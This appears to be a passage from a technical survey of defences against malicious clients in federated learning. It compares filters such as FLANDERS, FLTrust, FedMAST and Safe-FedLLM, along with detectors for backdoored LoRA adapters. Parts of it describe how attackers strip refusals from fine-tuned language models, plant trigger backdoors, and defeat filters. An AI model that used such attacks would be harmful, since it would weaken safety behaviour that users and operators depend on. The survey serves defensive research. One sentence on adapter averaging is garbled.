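With one client and one weight, A and B are single numbers. If the client's last three models were 1.00, 0.90 and 0.81, the fitted factor is 0.9 and the forecast is about 0.73. A new model at 0.74 scores about 0.0001, while one at 1.20 scores 0.22. The forecast comes from past models, so malicious clients can't evade detection simply by outnumbering the others in the current round.

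Gabrielli and colleagues tested the filter with 100 clients that all took part in every round, against four attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. They sampled 500 weights to keep the computation manageable. When 80% of clients were malicious, the filter removed all of them and no honest clients on four image datasets. Plain averaging after filtering reached 75–84% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 11–21% without the filter. On CIFAR-10 it reached only 32–33%, but without the filter accuracy was no better than chance.

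The filter did worse against one attack when only 20% of clients were malicious. On the digits data, 13% of the clients it removed were malicious, compared with the 20% expected from random removal.

In every reported test, the share of removed clients that were malicious (precision) equals the share of malicious clients that were removed (recall). This happens when a filter removes as many clients as there are attackers, so the tests appear to have set k correctly. Gabrielli and colleagues present the filter as not needing the number of attackers, but an operator would still have to choose k or some other cut-off.

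FLDetector did no better than chance in these tests, partly because Gabrielli and colleagues chose new attackers at random in each round. FLDetector averages a client's scores on the assumption that malicious clients stay malicious. The setup is realistic if attackers compromise honest devices during training, but it is not a fair test of FLDetector if the same few clients are malicious throughout.

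FLANDERS is vulnerable when attackers can reproduce its forecasts. In a test where they knew exactly which weights the server had sampled, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10% with the filter and 25% with plain averaging, probably because the filter rejected honest models in favour of malicious ones. When the attackers had to guess the sample, accuracy was only two percentage points lower with the filter, so the filter's security depends heavily on keeping the sample secret.

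### Running the full check only after an alarm

To avoid discarding honest updates when nobody attacks, Han and colleagues use a cheap alarm to decide whether to run the full filter. For each client, the server computes the cosine similarity between its current model and two references, its own previous model and the previous shared model. If any similarity falls below a threshold γ, the server starts a second check. This measures each model's distance from the previous shared model and removes clients whose distance exceeds

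μ + λσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances. Both checks use only the second-to-last layer. Clients can also verify a cryptographic proof that the server ran the checks correctly.

With ten clients, four of them malicious, and γ = 0.5, the alarm was correct in at least 93% of rounds for every attack tested. However, the threshold is lenient, because a change at right angles to the reference must be about 1.7 times as long as the reference to lower the cosine to 0.5. An alarm with this threshold is well suited to catching random weights but could easily miss a small backdoor added late in training.

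Han and colleagues call the second check a three-sigma rule, but they found that λ = 0.5 worked best with 40% malicious clients. For example, if six honest clients lie at distance 1 and four malicious ones at distance 5, the mean is 2.6 and the standard deviation is 2.07. With λ = 3 the threshold is 8.8, so the server removes nobody. With λ = 0.5 it is 3.6, so the server removes all four attackers. A threshold of λ = 3 could never flag anyone in a group of ten, because no client in a group that size can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations above the mean.

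Because the threshold is low, a false alarm can remove many honest clients. If honest distances follow a bell curve, λ = 0.5 removes about 31% of honest clients whenever the second check runs. Han and colleagues prove an upper limit on this error that falls quickly as λ grows, but at λ = 0.5 the limit is 70%. They also assume that at least half of the clients are honest and that attackers don't adapt to the defence. They suggest changes for adaptive attackers but did not test these changes.

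A check that needs even less computation uses the training loss that each client reports. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026) reduce a client's weight for several rounds if its loss changes too little or too much. With five clients and one attacker, accuracy on handwritten digits was 84%, compared with 41% for plain averaging. This is weak evidence because the attack consisted of false loss reports. Plain averaging ignores those reports, and the paper doesn't explain what else lowered its accuracy. A client that can lie about its loss could also avoid detection by reporting a smooth decline.

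### Small changes that persist

History is most useful when a harmful change is too small to detect in one round but continues in the same direction over several rounds. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) describes FedMAST, a detector for such changes. It computes 22 features of each update, such as its length, its direction and how much of the change falls in particular layers. It then scores the update on three tests: how its features compare with those of the current round's updates, whether pairs of features that should change together do so, and how its features compare with those of previously accepted updates. The server normally rejects a client that fails at least two of the three.

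A separate test follows the shape of each client's updates over time. It measures how much of a layer's change lies along its strongest direction and how evenly the change spreads over all directions. The server combines these measurements into a signed score s and keeps a running average D:

D = 0.7 × previous D + 0.3 × s

If s is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of D settles at about 0.42. If s is always 1, D is always 1. The sign matters because positive and negative noise partly cancel in the average, while a steady shift is preserved.

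Subramanian and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. FedMAST kept the success rate of six backdoor attacks between 0.9% and 2.6%. The hardest attack, which aligned each layer of a malicious update with honest updates, succeeded on 100% of triggered images against AlignIns and 95% against FLAME.

They removed parts of FedMAST to see which ones stopped this attack.

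| Version | Attack success | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.2% | 99.7% | 23.0% |
| Without the shape test | 24.1% | 29.6% | 25.0% |
| Shape test without signs or memory | 22.7% | 34.6% | 28.5% |
| Without stored history | 5.7% | 67.5% | 18.2% |

A shape test that used neither signs nor memory performed almost as badly as no shape test. Against another attack, the shape test caught no malicious updates while the other scores caught all of them, so the evidence supports combining the tests more than relying on any one of them.

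FedMAST also rejects between 4% and 24% of honest updates, depending on the attack. The shape test contributes to this because its threshold is the 85th percentile of clients' scores, subject to a minimum, so up to 15% of clients with enough history can exceed it even when every client is honest.

A few honest clients accounted for many of the wrongful rejections. Across the six experiments, the server rejected five honest clients 69% of the time, compared with 13.5% for honest clients overall. In a test with more uneven data, it rejected the five worst-affected clients 83% of the time, although their mix of classes was not especially unusual. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so it did not reveal the problem.

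### A baseline that may already be poisoned

FedMAST's main tests began with a stored history of 50 rounds without attacks, which few operators could be sure of having. Subramanian and colleagues also ran a test with no stored history and an attack from round 1. The server accepted the malicious updates in the first two rounds, and attack success reached about 20%. It then rejected all 98 later malicious updates. However, this test used an attack that enlarges malicious updates rather than the layer-aligned attack, for which history matters more.

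FLANDERS has no forecast in the first round either. Gabrielli and colleagues recommend using a robust rule such as Krum for that round, but these rules need an honest majority. The filter is therefore least protected at the start when most clients are malicious, which is the situation they designed it for.

Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, rely even more on a clean start. Their server treats the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds as safe. In each of these rounds it compares the clients' last-layer gradients by cosine similarity, splits the clients into two groups with k-means and keeps the larger, denser group. It records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that group's similarity scores. Later, it accepts a client with similarity s only if

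|s − μ| / σ ≤ z

for a fixed cut-off z. With μ = 0.6, σ = 0.1 and z = 2, the accepted range is 0.4 to 0.8.

The experiments on GShield used 50 clients, half of them selected in each round, and attackers who relabelled one class as another. On darknet traffic data, with a quarter of clients malicious and five safe rounds, the model correctly classified 77% of examples from the attacked class. With four other defences, including FLAME, it correctly classified at most 0.2%. The advantage was smaller on clothing images, where the figure was 92% with GShield and 81–89% with the other defences. More safe rounds didn't always help, as the figure for darknet traffic fell to 62% with 15 safe rounds.

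Sameera and colleagues added attackers only after the safe rounds, so they didn't test a poisoned baseline. If a fifth of the clients in the baseline were malicious, with similarities around 0.2 and the same spread as the honest clients, the mean would fall to 0.52 and the standard deviation would rise to about 0.19. The accepted range would then be roughly 0.14 to 0.90, which includes most of the malicious updates. The clustering step might remove the malicious clients first, but it can also remove unusual honest ones. These honest clients would never contribute to the baseline and might then fail the test for the rest of training.

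### New identities and new data

A client's history is of little use to the server if the client appears only once. FLANDERS compares such a client with the current shared model instead of with its own past, and Han and colleagues propose a similar fallback. Gabrielli and colleagues accept that FLANDERS, their filter, becomes comparable to simpler rules when the clients are phones, which rarely return. It is better suited to groups of organisations.

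A client can create the same problem deliberately by returning under a new identifier, which lets it start again with no record. FedMAST requires identifiers that stay the same, even if they don't reveal who the client is. Its shape test starts only after a client has appeared five times, which takes about 50 rounds on average when a tenth of clients take part in each round. Subramanian and colleagues left identity resets for future work. A group of hospitals can check who its members are, but an open system needs some way to make new identities hard to obtain.

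An honest client's data can also change. In the FLDetector example, suppose the fifth client gets new patients and its gradient changes from x − 5 to x − 3. At x = 0.5, it sends −2.5 instead of the predicted −4.5. The next prediction starts from the new gradient, so the large error doesn't recur, and averaging over several rounds reduces its effect.

Other detectors may be more likely to flag an honest client whose data changes. FLANDERS replaces a rejected model in its history with the client's previous model or the shared one. This keeps poisoned models out of the forecasts, but it could also stop the forecasts from adapting to an honest client's new data. GShield doesn't update its baseline after the safe rounds. The experiments with FLANDERS, FedMAST and GShield gave each client a fixed dataset, so they don't show how often a real change in a client's data would cause a false alarm.

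### Comparing clients with the server's own update

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect a small, clean set of examples, called the root dataset. In each round the server trains the shared model on these examples and obtains its own update, g₀. Each client's trust score is the cosine similarity between its update and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative:

TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

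The server then rescales every client's update to the length of g₀ and averages the results, using the trust scores as weights. Rescaling stops a client from gaining influence by sending a very long update.

The three clients from the first example sent A = (0.4, 0.2), B = (0.2, 0.4) and C = (−1.0, 0.6). The table gives their trust scores for two possible server updates.

| Client | g₀ = (0.3, 0.3) | g₀ = (0, 0.4) |
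|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| C | 0 | 0.51 |
| Combined update | (0.28, 0.28) | (0.08, 0.27) |

The first g₀ might come from root data that resemble A's and B's, and the second from root data that also include some patients like C's. C sends the same update in both cases, but the server ignores it in the first and trusts it more than A's in the second. Ignoring it is right if C is malicious, but if C is a hospital with rare patients, it has been excluded because the first root dataset lacks patients like its own.

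Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets with fewer than 100 root examples. On handwritten digits, the model trained with FLTrust had a 4% error rate under every attack tested, while one attack raised Krum's error rate from 10% to 90%. FLTrust also kept the error rate at 4% when 60% of clients were malicious and used an attack designed to defeat it. It can tolerate a malicious majority because it compares each client's update with a reference from the server, not with other clients' updates.

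This protection requires root data that don't differ too much from the clients' data overall, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. Such data may be easy to collect for digits but hard to collect for private messages or rare diseases. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes that the server generate its own dataset for detection. The server then doesn't need to collect examples, but generated data can also fail to represent the clients that differ most from the rest.

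Clean root data contain no backdoor triggers, so the trust score is only an indirect test for backdoors. Cao and colleagues' method resisted a backdoor attack that enlarges malicious updates, and its rescaling directly counters that enlargement. A backdoor update of normal length that also improves the main task could still have a high cosine similarity with g₀.

### Testing models on trusted examples

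Trusted examples can also show what a client's model does. In *FedReason* (Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026), a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, runs code every ten rounds to analyse the clients' weights. It reads summaries such as update lengths and similarities, and can test a few candidate models on 500 trusted images. It then writes a short program that the server uses to combine updates until the next call. The server never trains on the trusted images.

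They compared this system with FLTrust on CIFAR-10. Three of the ten clients were malicious and either reversed and enlarged their updates or trained on false labels. The table shows the final accuracy, averaged over two runs.

| Method | Reversed updates | False labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10.0% | 78.9% |
| Median | 57.2% | 71.2% |
| FLTrust | 86.0% | 86.2% |
| FedReason | 85.2% | 84.9% |

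FedReason excluded all three clients that sent reversed updates, starting in the first round, and excluded no honest clients. False labels were harder to detect. In one run, the language model flagged a suspicious group of three clients in round 11 and tested their models separately. The models classified 6%, 8% and 13% of the trusted images correctly, while the model from an honest client with very uneven data classified 38% correctly. Accuracy on trusted images is stronger evidence than distance alone because it distinguishes an unusual model that still works from one that has learned the wrong labels.

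In one run without attackers, the language model had no access to the trusted images, and accuracy fell from 73.8% to 38.8%. The language model had taken a harmful rule from an example in its instructions and had no test results to show that it should stop using it. With the images, it did not use the rule in the matching run and stopped using it after ten rounds in another.

In a run with no attackers, the language model also wrongly excluded two clients in 36 of 40 rounds. Both were among the clients that trained a narrower version of the network. They had no images of class 9, so honest training made their models less likely to predict it, and the language model treated this as a sign of false labels. The test on trusted images covered only the full-width network, so it didn't reveal the damage to the narrower one. The narrower network's accuracy was 53–54% at the checkpoints where the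 server excluded the two clients, and 59–63% where it included them.

Ruzbahani and colleagues did not test a biased set of trusted images or attackers who knew how the system worked, and all ten clients took part in every round. A language model may be able to weigh more kinds of evidence than a fixed rule, but in these tests it was slightly less accurate than FLTrust under both attacks.

A trusted reference can also become available after training, when someone finds an input that the finished model misclassifies because of an attack. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* uses such an input and stored checkpoints to work out which clients were responsible. Its method, FLForensics, identified malicious clients with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in all experiments and flagged no honest ones on CIFAR-10. A version that used only the misclassified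 input flagged more than 10% of honest clients, because it could not distinguish one group of them from the attackers.

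## Experiments on federated language models

When clients fine-tune a language model together, the server usually receives LoRA factors instead of full updates. The harm from an attack can also be harder to measure. An attack may stop the model from refusing dangerous requests without making its answers to ordinary questions worse, so the server can't rely on a drop in accuracy to detect it.

### Losing refusals but not helpfulness

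*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that later researchers have reused. Ten clients fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA, with three taking part in each round. Seven of the ten trained on ordinary chat logs from the LMSYS-Chat collection. The other three trained on harmful questions paired with answers that complied, from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The final model refused 49.8% of harmful test requests, compared with 82.9% without the attack. Its helpfulness score hardly changed, at 4.14 out of ten with the attack and 4.19 without it.

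Six existing defences, including Krum, the median and FoolsGold, raised the refusal rate to at most 56.0%. Ye and colleagues argue that honest and malicious data teach the model much the same behaviour, answering fully and directly. In a further test with five datasets, the cosine similarities between clients' updates showed no clusters, and Krum gave two honest clients a weight of zero.

Ye and colleagues therefore repaired the combined model instead of trying to identify the malicious clients. After the last round, the server trained it for 500 steps on 1,000 examples written by another language model, some of which were harmful requests paired with refusals. The refusal rate rose to 77.3%, and helpfulness was 4.23. This may be enough for an operator who only needs a safe model, but the malicious clients stay in the federation and can do the same damage in the next training run.

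### A probe trained on labelled updates

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, took a different approach and trained a classifier on examples of honest and malicious updates. Their probe uses only the B matrices in the model's first transformer layer. It takes the change in each B since the start of local training, joins the changes into one long list x, and scales the list to length 1. The probability that the update is malicious is then

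s = σ(a · x + c)

The weights a and the constant c come from training, and σ converts any number into a probability. If a · x + c is 3, for example, s is 0.95, which is above the probe's threshold of 0.8.

To get labelled examples for the probe, Tao and colleagues simulated ten rounds of federated training in which half of the clients were malicious. Honest clients trained on LMSYS-Chat and WildChat, another set of chat logs. Malicious clients trained on BeaverTails and on MaliciousGen, a set of harmful questions and answers written by a language model. The probe stays fixed once the real training begins.

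Three defences convert the probe's scores into a weight for each client in the average:

- **Step-Level** scores the adapter after each of a client's ten local training steps. The weight is the share of steps that look honest, with recent rounds counting more.
- **Client-Level** scores only the final update and averages the resulting weights over the rounds in which the client took part. Even a client with a score of 1 keeps a weight of 0.13 for that round.
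- **Shadow-Level** has each client train a second adapter, which the server uses only for scoring. If the probe flags a share ρ of the steps, the weight is (1 − ρ)⁷, so a client with two of its ten steps flagged keeps a weight of 0.21.

The server also skips a round if the average weight is below 0.2, because it would otherwise rescale very small weights and give malicious clients full influence.

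Tao and colleagues tested these defences on Llama 3.1 8B with ten clients, three of them malicious. The table gives the results for LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails. The rule-based safety score depends on whether answers to harmful requests contain refusal phrases. The second safety score comes from a language model that judges each answer.

| Method | Rule-based safety | Model-judged safety | Helpfulness |
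|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attackers | 90.77 | 75.77 | 2.72 |
| Plain averaging | 51.73 | 14.81 | 3.18 |
| MultiKrum | 60.19 | 20.58 | 2.96 |
| FLAME | 52.50 | 18.46 | 3.03 |
| Step-Level | 88.85 | 76.35 | 3.07 |
| Client-Level | 84.42 | 65.96 | 3.05 |
| Shadow-Level | 91.92 | 77.12 | 3.20 |

Shadow-Level kept the model about as safe as it was without attackers. MultiKrum recovered less than a quarter of the loss in the rule-based score, and FLAME, which clusters updates by direction, recovered almost none. Helpfulness was lowest in the run without attackers, so it did not reveal the attack. The rule-based score understates the damage, because about half of the attacked model's answers passed the rules but only 15% passed the judge.

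The other results are less consistent. When honest clients held WildChat data, Step-Level restored safety but reduced helpfulness to 3.02, compared with 4.17 without attackers. On Qwen2.5 7B, again with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, Step-Level and Client-Level had rule-based scores of 70.4 and 69.0. MultiKrum and FLAME did better, at 72.9 and 77.9, and Shadow-Level reached 97.9, about the same as the clean run. Distance-based rules therefore don't always fail on language models, and how much they help seems to depend on the model.

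Tao and colleagues also report that, in the Llama test above, Client-Level caught every malicious update but flagged 7.5% of honest ones, while Shadow-Level made no errors. These percentages match counts from only 60 updates (three clients per round for 20 rounds), so 7.5% means three of 40 honest updates. Client-Level's false positive rate reached 17% with other shares of malicious clients.

### What the probe depends on

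The probe sees only B, and the same adapter can have many different B matrices. Suppose two clients have identical data and both start with B at zero, but one starts with A and the other with −A. If G is the gradient for the full weight matrix and η is the learning rate, the first training step changes B by

ΔB = −ηGAᵀ

The second client's change is the negative of the first's, although their products BA are equal. If c = 0 and a · x is 3 for the first client, it is −3 for the second. The probe then scores the first client 0.95 and the second 0.05, even though both make the same change to the model.

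Tao and colleagues avoided this by giving every client the same initial adapter, generated with the random seed used in the probe's training. They list this requirement as a limitation. A server can meet it by sending the starting matrices to every client. But a probe built for one federation may be useless in another that starts from different matrices, and Tao and colleagues warn that it may also transfer poorly to other base models.

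The probe also becomes less reliable during training. As the shared model changes and the learning rate falls, updates look less like the examples the probe learned from, and the precision of Step-Level and Client-Level steadily declines. Both defences therefore fix each client's weight after round 20 of 100, so a client that turns malicious in round 21 would keep the weight it received while honest.

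Shadow-Level doesn't need this freeze, but it doubles the number of trainable weights and relies on clients to train both the shadow and main adapters on the same data. The server scores the shadow adapter but averages the main one, so the scores are meaningless if the training data differ. The simulated attackers used the same data for both, but a Byzantine client could use different data.

The experiments don't show how the probe handles unfamiliar kinds of harm, because its training examples came from the same four datasets as the tests. Tao and colleagues removed overlapping examples, which rules out simple memorisation, but the probe could still have learned to recognise the style or topics of BeaverTails instead of the loss of refusals. An honest client that trains on harmful questions paired with refusals would help check this, because its data would cover the same topics as the malicious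 data but have the opposite effect on the model. Clients that teach insecure code or false medical advice would test whether the probe generalises to other harms.

### Signatures from normalisation layers

*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that needs no labelled attacks. It uses only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network and contain few of its weights (38,400 of about 124 million in the smallest version of GPT-2). The filter takes the change in these weights during local training as each client's signature.

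The server keeps a history bank with the latest signature from every client it has seen. For each coordinate, it calculates the median m and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from m. It then rescales each current signature value v:

z = (v − m) / MAD

For the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0, the median is 1.1 and the MAD is 0.1, so 5.0 gets a z of 39. But 5.0 is only 2 standard deviations from the mean, because it inflates both the mean and the standard deviation.

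The server next decides whether the round's clients form one population or two. It fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as one or more bell-shaped groups, first with one group and then with two. It compares the fits using the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2 ln L + p ln N

Here L is the likelihood of the data under the model, p is the number of fitted parameters and N is the number of clients in the round. The server chooses the model with the lower BIC. If that model has one group, the server keeps all the clients. If it has two, the server keeps the group whose members typically lie closer to the bank's median.

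This last rule is an advantage over methods that keep the larger group. Li and colleagues used 200 clients, up to 80 of them malicious, and drew 20 at random per round. When 80 are malicious, malicious clients outnumber honest ones in roughly one round in nine, but the median of the whole bank can still be honest. Screening began once the bank covered 100 clients, which takes about seven rounds, and the server didn't update the shared model until then.

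The malicious clients trained the model to predict a random word or word fragment in place of every correct one. The table shows the perplexity of the final models when 40% of clients were malicious. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the correct text, and lower is better.

| Model type and text | Similar data: best other method | Similar data: FedLNS | Uneven data: best other method | Uneven data: FedLNS |
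|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, WikiText | 1,450 | 1,282 | 1,580 | 1,287 |
| BERT, Tiny Shakespeare | 726 | 698 | 732 | 658 |
| LLaMA, StackOverflow | 229 | 217 | 233 | 220 |

FedLNS had the lowest perplexity in all six settings, even though MultiKrum and the trimmed mean were given the true share of malicious clients. For the GPT-style model with similar data, FedLNS's perplexity rose by 2.8% as the malicious share increased from zero to 40%, compared with 15% for FLAME and 28% for plain averaging.

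These are weak language models, however. A perplexity of 1,282 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,282 equally likely options. Li and colleagues trained all the models from scratch. Random targets are also a much cruder attack than fluent but harmful answers. The researchers measured the final model and not the filter's decisions, so it is unclear how many honest clients the filter removed.

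Using BIC to choose between one group and two may protect honest clients less than it seems to. With 20 clients, BIC prefers two groups if the second raises ln L by more than about 3 per coordinate. A group containing a single client can do this easily because its fitted spread shrinks almost to zero, so BIC could in principle prefer two groups even when every client is honest. In a separate test, always using two groups gave almost the same final results as letting BIC choose.

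Li and colleagues exclude adaptive attackers who control many identities, return under a new identity, or train their normalisation weights to resemble honest signatures. They also assume that malicious clients are a minority. Ordinary LoRA training freezes the normalisation layers, which would make every signature zero, so an operator would have to make those layers trainable to use the filter.

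### Checking the product and the combined adapter

In *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed that checking each LoRA factor separately can miss harm that comes from the factors' product. A server that receives both factors can avoid this by comparing products, which takes little computation.

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector called HMP-GAE. The server computes how far each client's product has moved from the shared one and links each client to its nearest neighbours. A small neural network learns to reproduce these links. The server gives less weight to clients whose links the network reproduces badly or whose position has changed a lot since the previous round.

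The HMP-GAE experiments used five honest and two malicious clients, which trained models of 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters to sort news articles and questions by topic. On news articles, HMP-GAE gave both attackers weights near zero and kept all five honest clients. FoolsGold also suppressed the attackers, but with both models it reduced one honest client's weight to almost zero in most rounds. Its accuracy was still within two percentage points of HMP-GAE's, at 88.0% against 89.0% for the smaller model and 89.6% against 91.4% for the larger, so overall accuracy gave little indication that a fifth of the honest clients had been excluded.

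HMP-GAE had the highest accuracy in all four combinations of model and dataset, but seven clients are too few to estimate a false positive rate. The comparison also has no run without attackers, so it doesn't show how much damage the attack caused or how much of that damage the defence prevented.

Checking every client's product may still not be enough, because HMP-GAE and many other systems average the factors separately. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* expands the result into its parts, as *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) does for any number of clients. For two clients with equal weight, the combined adapter is

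¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

The two middle terms pair one client's B with the other's A, and neither client trained or tested those pairs. With ten clients, 90 of the 100 terms mix clients in this way. The server should therefore also test the combined adapter, or average the products so that these terms don't arise.

### Honest clients with poisoned data

A client that follows the protocol can still send an update containing a backdoor if it trains on contaminated text from the internet. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) studied this in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, using ten clients, two models of 7 billion weights and two sets of factual questions. When a tenth of the training examples, spread across all clients, contained a backdoor, the final model gave the planted response to 93–99.5% of inputs with the trigger. Its accuracy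 on ordinary questions stayed largely intact.

Krum and FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates, kept attack success near zero while fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data. Once these clients became the majority, every tested defence failed, as the theory predicts. *ProtegoFed* (2026) also found existing defences largely ineffective against scattered poisoned examples, and it works on the training data instead.

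Zhao and colleagues also tracked how strongly the backdoor showed up in the updates. Its signal grew quickly in the early rounds, peaked and then faded. Once the shared model has learned the planted response, triggered examples produce almost no error, so they barely affect the clients' updates, which look normal again. A server that starts checking late could therefore find only normal updates even though its model already contains the backdoor. To measure the signal, they needed to know which clients were affected, so the measurement shows when the backdoor is visible in updates but can't be used to detect it.

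In this case, the operator would also do better to help a flagged client clean its dataset than to remove the client. Removal would discard the client's good data and leave the contaminated source available to everyone else.

### Weight statistics and behavioural probes

People who download LoRA adapters from public websites face a similar problem, because they have the weights but not the training data. *PEFTGuard* (2024) describes an early detector that classifies adapters from their weights alone, and reports that it works on attacks, ranks and fine-tuning methods absent from its training data.

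In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) use a simpler classifier based on the product BA. They calculate the product's singular values, which measure its strength in each independent direction and don't depend on how it is factored. A backdoor is often a simple link from a trigger to a response, so they expected it to concentrate the change in one direction. For example, if the singular values are 8, 1 and 1, the strongest direction has 80% of the total, compared with 40% if they are 4, 3 and 3. The classifier combines five such statistics from each of four attention matrices in one layer.

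Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained the classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion weights. It then classified 50 new adapters of each kind without an error. This is a strong result, but with only 50 clean test adapters, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 6%. The backdoored test adapters used the same two types of trigger as the training ones. The method also assumes that attackers don't adapt to the detector, and each new model family needs its own labelled examples.

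*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) compares weight statistics with behavioural probing on the same adapters. The adapters classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a language model, and the backdoor makes them label hijacking attempts as harmless. The behavioural test adds various phrases to known hijacking attempts and checks whether one phrase changes the answers far more often than the others, or whether the overall error rate is high.

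The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Test on Qwen 2.5 | AUC |
|---|---|
| Behavioural, 1.5B model, probes share words with the trigger | 1.00 |
| Behavioural, 1.5B model, probes share no words with the trigger | about 0.92 |
| Weight statistic, 1.5B model | 1.00 |
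| Same weight statistic, 7B model | 0.65 |

On the 7B model, the random seed affected the weight statistic more than the amount of poisoned data did. Only four of the 23 adapters in that test were clean, so the figure of 0.65 is imprecise. Weight thresholds also failed to carry over between adapter ranks on the 1.5B model, where the threshold chosen for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The behavioural thresholds worked without adjustment on the 7B model and on a small Llama model.

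Behavioural probing can also miss backdoors, because the defender has to guess words close to the trigger. An adapter trained on one reference to an internet standard responded to other references of the same type, but much less to citations of other standards with the same format. The search for a standout phrase failed completely on another trigger, which was made of common English words. On the 1.5B model, the weight statistic caught every backdoored adapter that the behavioural test missed when its probes shared no words with the trigger, so Lelle recommends using both.

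A federated server could run both tests on the adapters it receives, but the results may not carry over. Lelle tested finished adapters, each trained by one party, as did Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. A client's update after ten training steps is a much smaller change to an adapter that other clients have already shaped.

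## Experiments on personalised models and changing data

Most of the detectors covered so far compare clients that train one shared model on fixed data. In practice, many systems give each client its own model, and clients' data change with the seasons, their customers and their equipment. Personalisation can stop some attacks from reaching honest clients, but it often hides part of each client's model from the server. Changing data can make an honest client's updates inconsistent with its earlier ones, and history-based detectors look for that inconsistency.

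### What the server can and cannot inspect

*Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) divides personalised methods into two groups. With partial sharing, clients average some layers and keep the rest private. With full sharing, they train a complete global model together, and each also derives a personal model from it. Another approach is to train one model for each cluster of similar clients.

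| Method | What the server receives | What stays on the client |
|---|---|---|
| Private final layer (FedRep) | the layers that extract features | the classifier |
| Private normalisation layers (FedBN) | all other layers | the normalisation layers |
| Private adapter | the base model or a second, shared adapter | the private adapter |
| Personal model close to the global one (Ditto) | the client's update to the global model | the whole personal model |
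| One model per cluster (FedDrift) | the cluster models and clients' updates to them | only the data |

In FedRep, a client first trains its classifier with the feature extractor frozen, then trains the extractor with the classifier frozen. The client uploads only the extractor, so the server can never run the full model that the client's users rely on. Private adapters cause the same problem, and adapter versions from months apart are hard to compare even if a client uploads them.

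Clustering hides no weights, but the server relies on clients to report which model fits their data best.

### Ditto's penalty for leaving the global model

In Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, each client trains two models. One is a copy of the global model w, which the client trains and reports as usual. The other, v, stays on the client and minimises

F(v) + (λ/2)‖v − w‖²

F is the error on the client's own data. The second term penalises the personal model's squared distance from the global model, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. At λ = 0 the client learns alone, and as λ grows its personal model approaches the global one.

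Suppose a model has one weight and the client's error is (v − 3)²/2, which is lowest at 3. Setting the slope of the whole objective to zero gives

v = (3 + λw)/(1 + λ)

If honest training puts the global weight at 2 and an attack moves it to 12, the personal model changes as follows.

| λ | v when w = 2 | v when w = 12 | Shift due to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.91 | 3.82 | 0.91 |
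| 1 | 2.50 | 7.50 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 9.00 | 6.67 |
| very large | 2.00 | 12.00 | 10.00 |

The personal model moves by λ/(1 + λ) of the attack's effect on the global model and keeps 1/(1 + λ) of the client's difference from the global model. The two fractions add up to 1, so giving a client more protection from the attack means it learns less from the other clients.

Learning alone isn't always better, because the client's own optimum of 3 is an estimate from limited data. For a simple problem in which each client estimates one number, Li and colleagues derived the best λ:

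λ* = (σ²/n) · K / (Kτ² + (Kₐ/(K − 1))(τₐ² − τ²))

Each of K clients has n examples, and Kₐ of the clients are malicious. The noise in each example has variance σ². The true values have variance τ² across honest clients and a larger variance, τₐ², across malicious ones. With ten clients, σ²/n = 1 and τ² = 1, the best λ is 1 when no clients are malicious. If three are malicious and τₐ² = 31, the best λ falls to 0.5.

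A real client knows few of these quantities. In the experiments, clients chose λ using their own validation data, but Li and colleagues also assumed that each client could tell whether an attack was strong. The table gives honest clients' accuracy on clothing images.

| Attack | Malicious clients | Global model | Learning alone | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91.1% | 87.6% | 94.3% |
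| Wrong labels | 80% | 75.3% | 87.9% | 90.7% |
| Enlarged updates | 10% | 75.3% | 87.7% | 92.1% |
| Enlarged updates | 50% | 27.5% | 87.6% | 87.3% |

Ditto did no better than clients training alone under the strongest attack, or on handwritten characters when 20% of clients sent enlarged updates. Personalisation still benefited from robust aggregation. When 10% of clients sent enlarged updates on the same dataset, Ditto alone reached 69.5%, clipping alone 79.5%, and the two together 81.3%.

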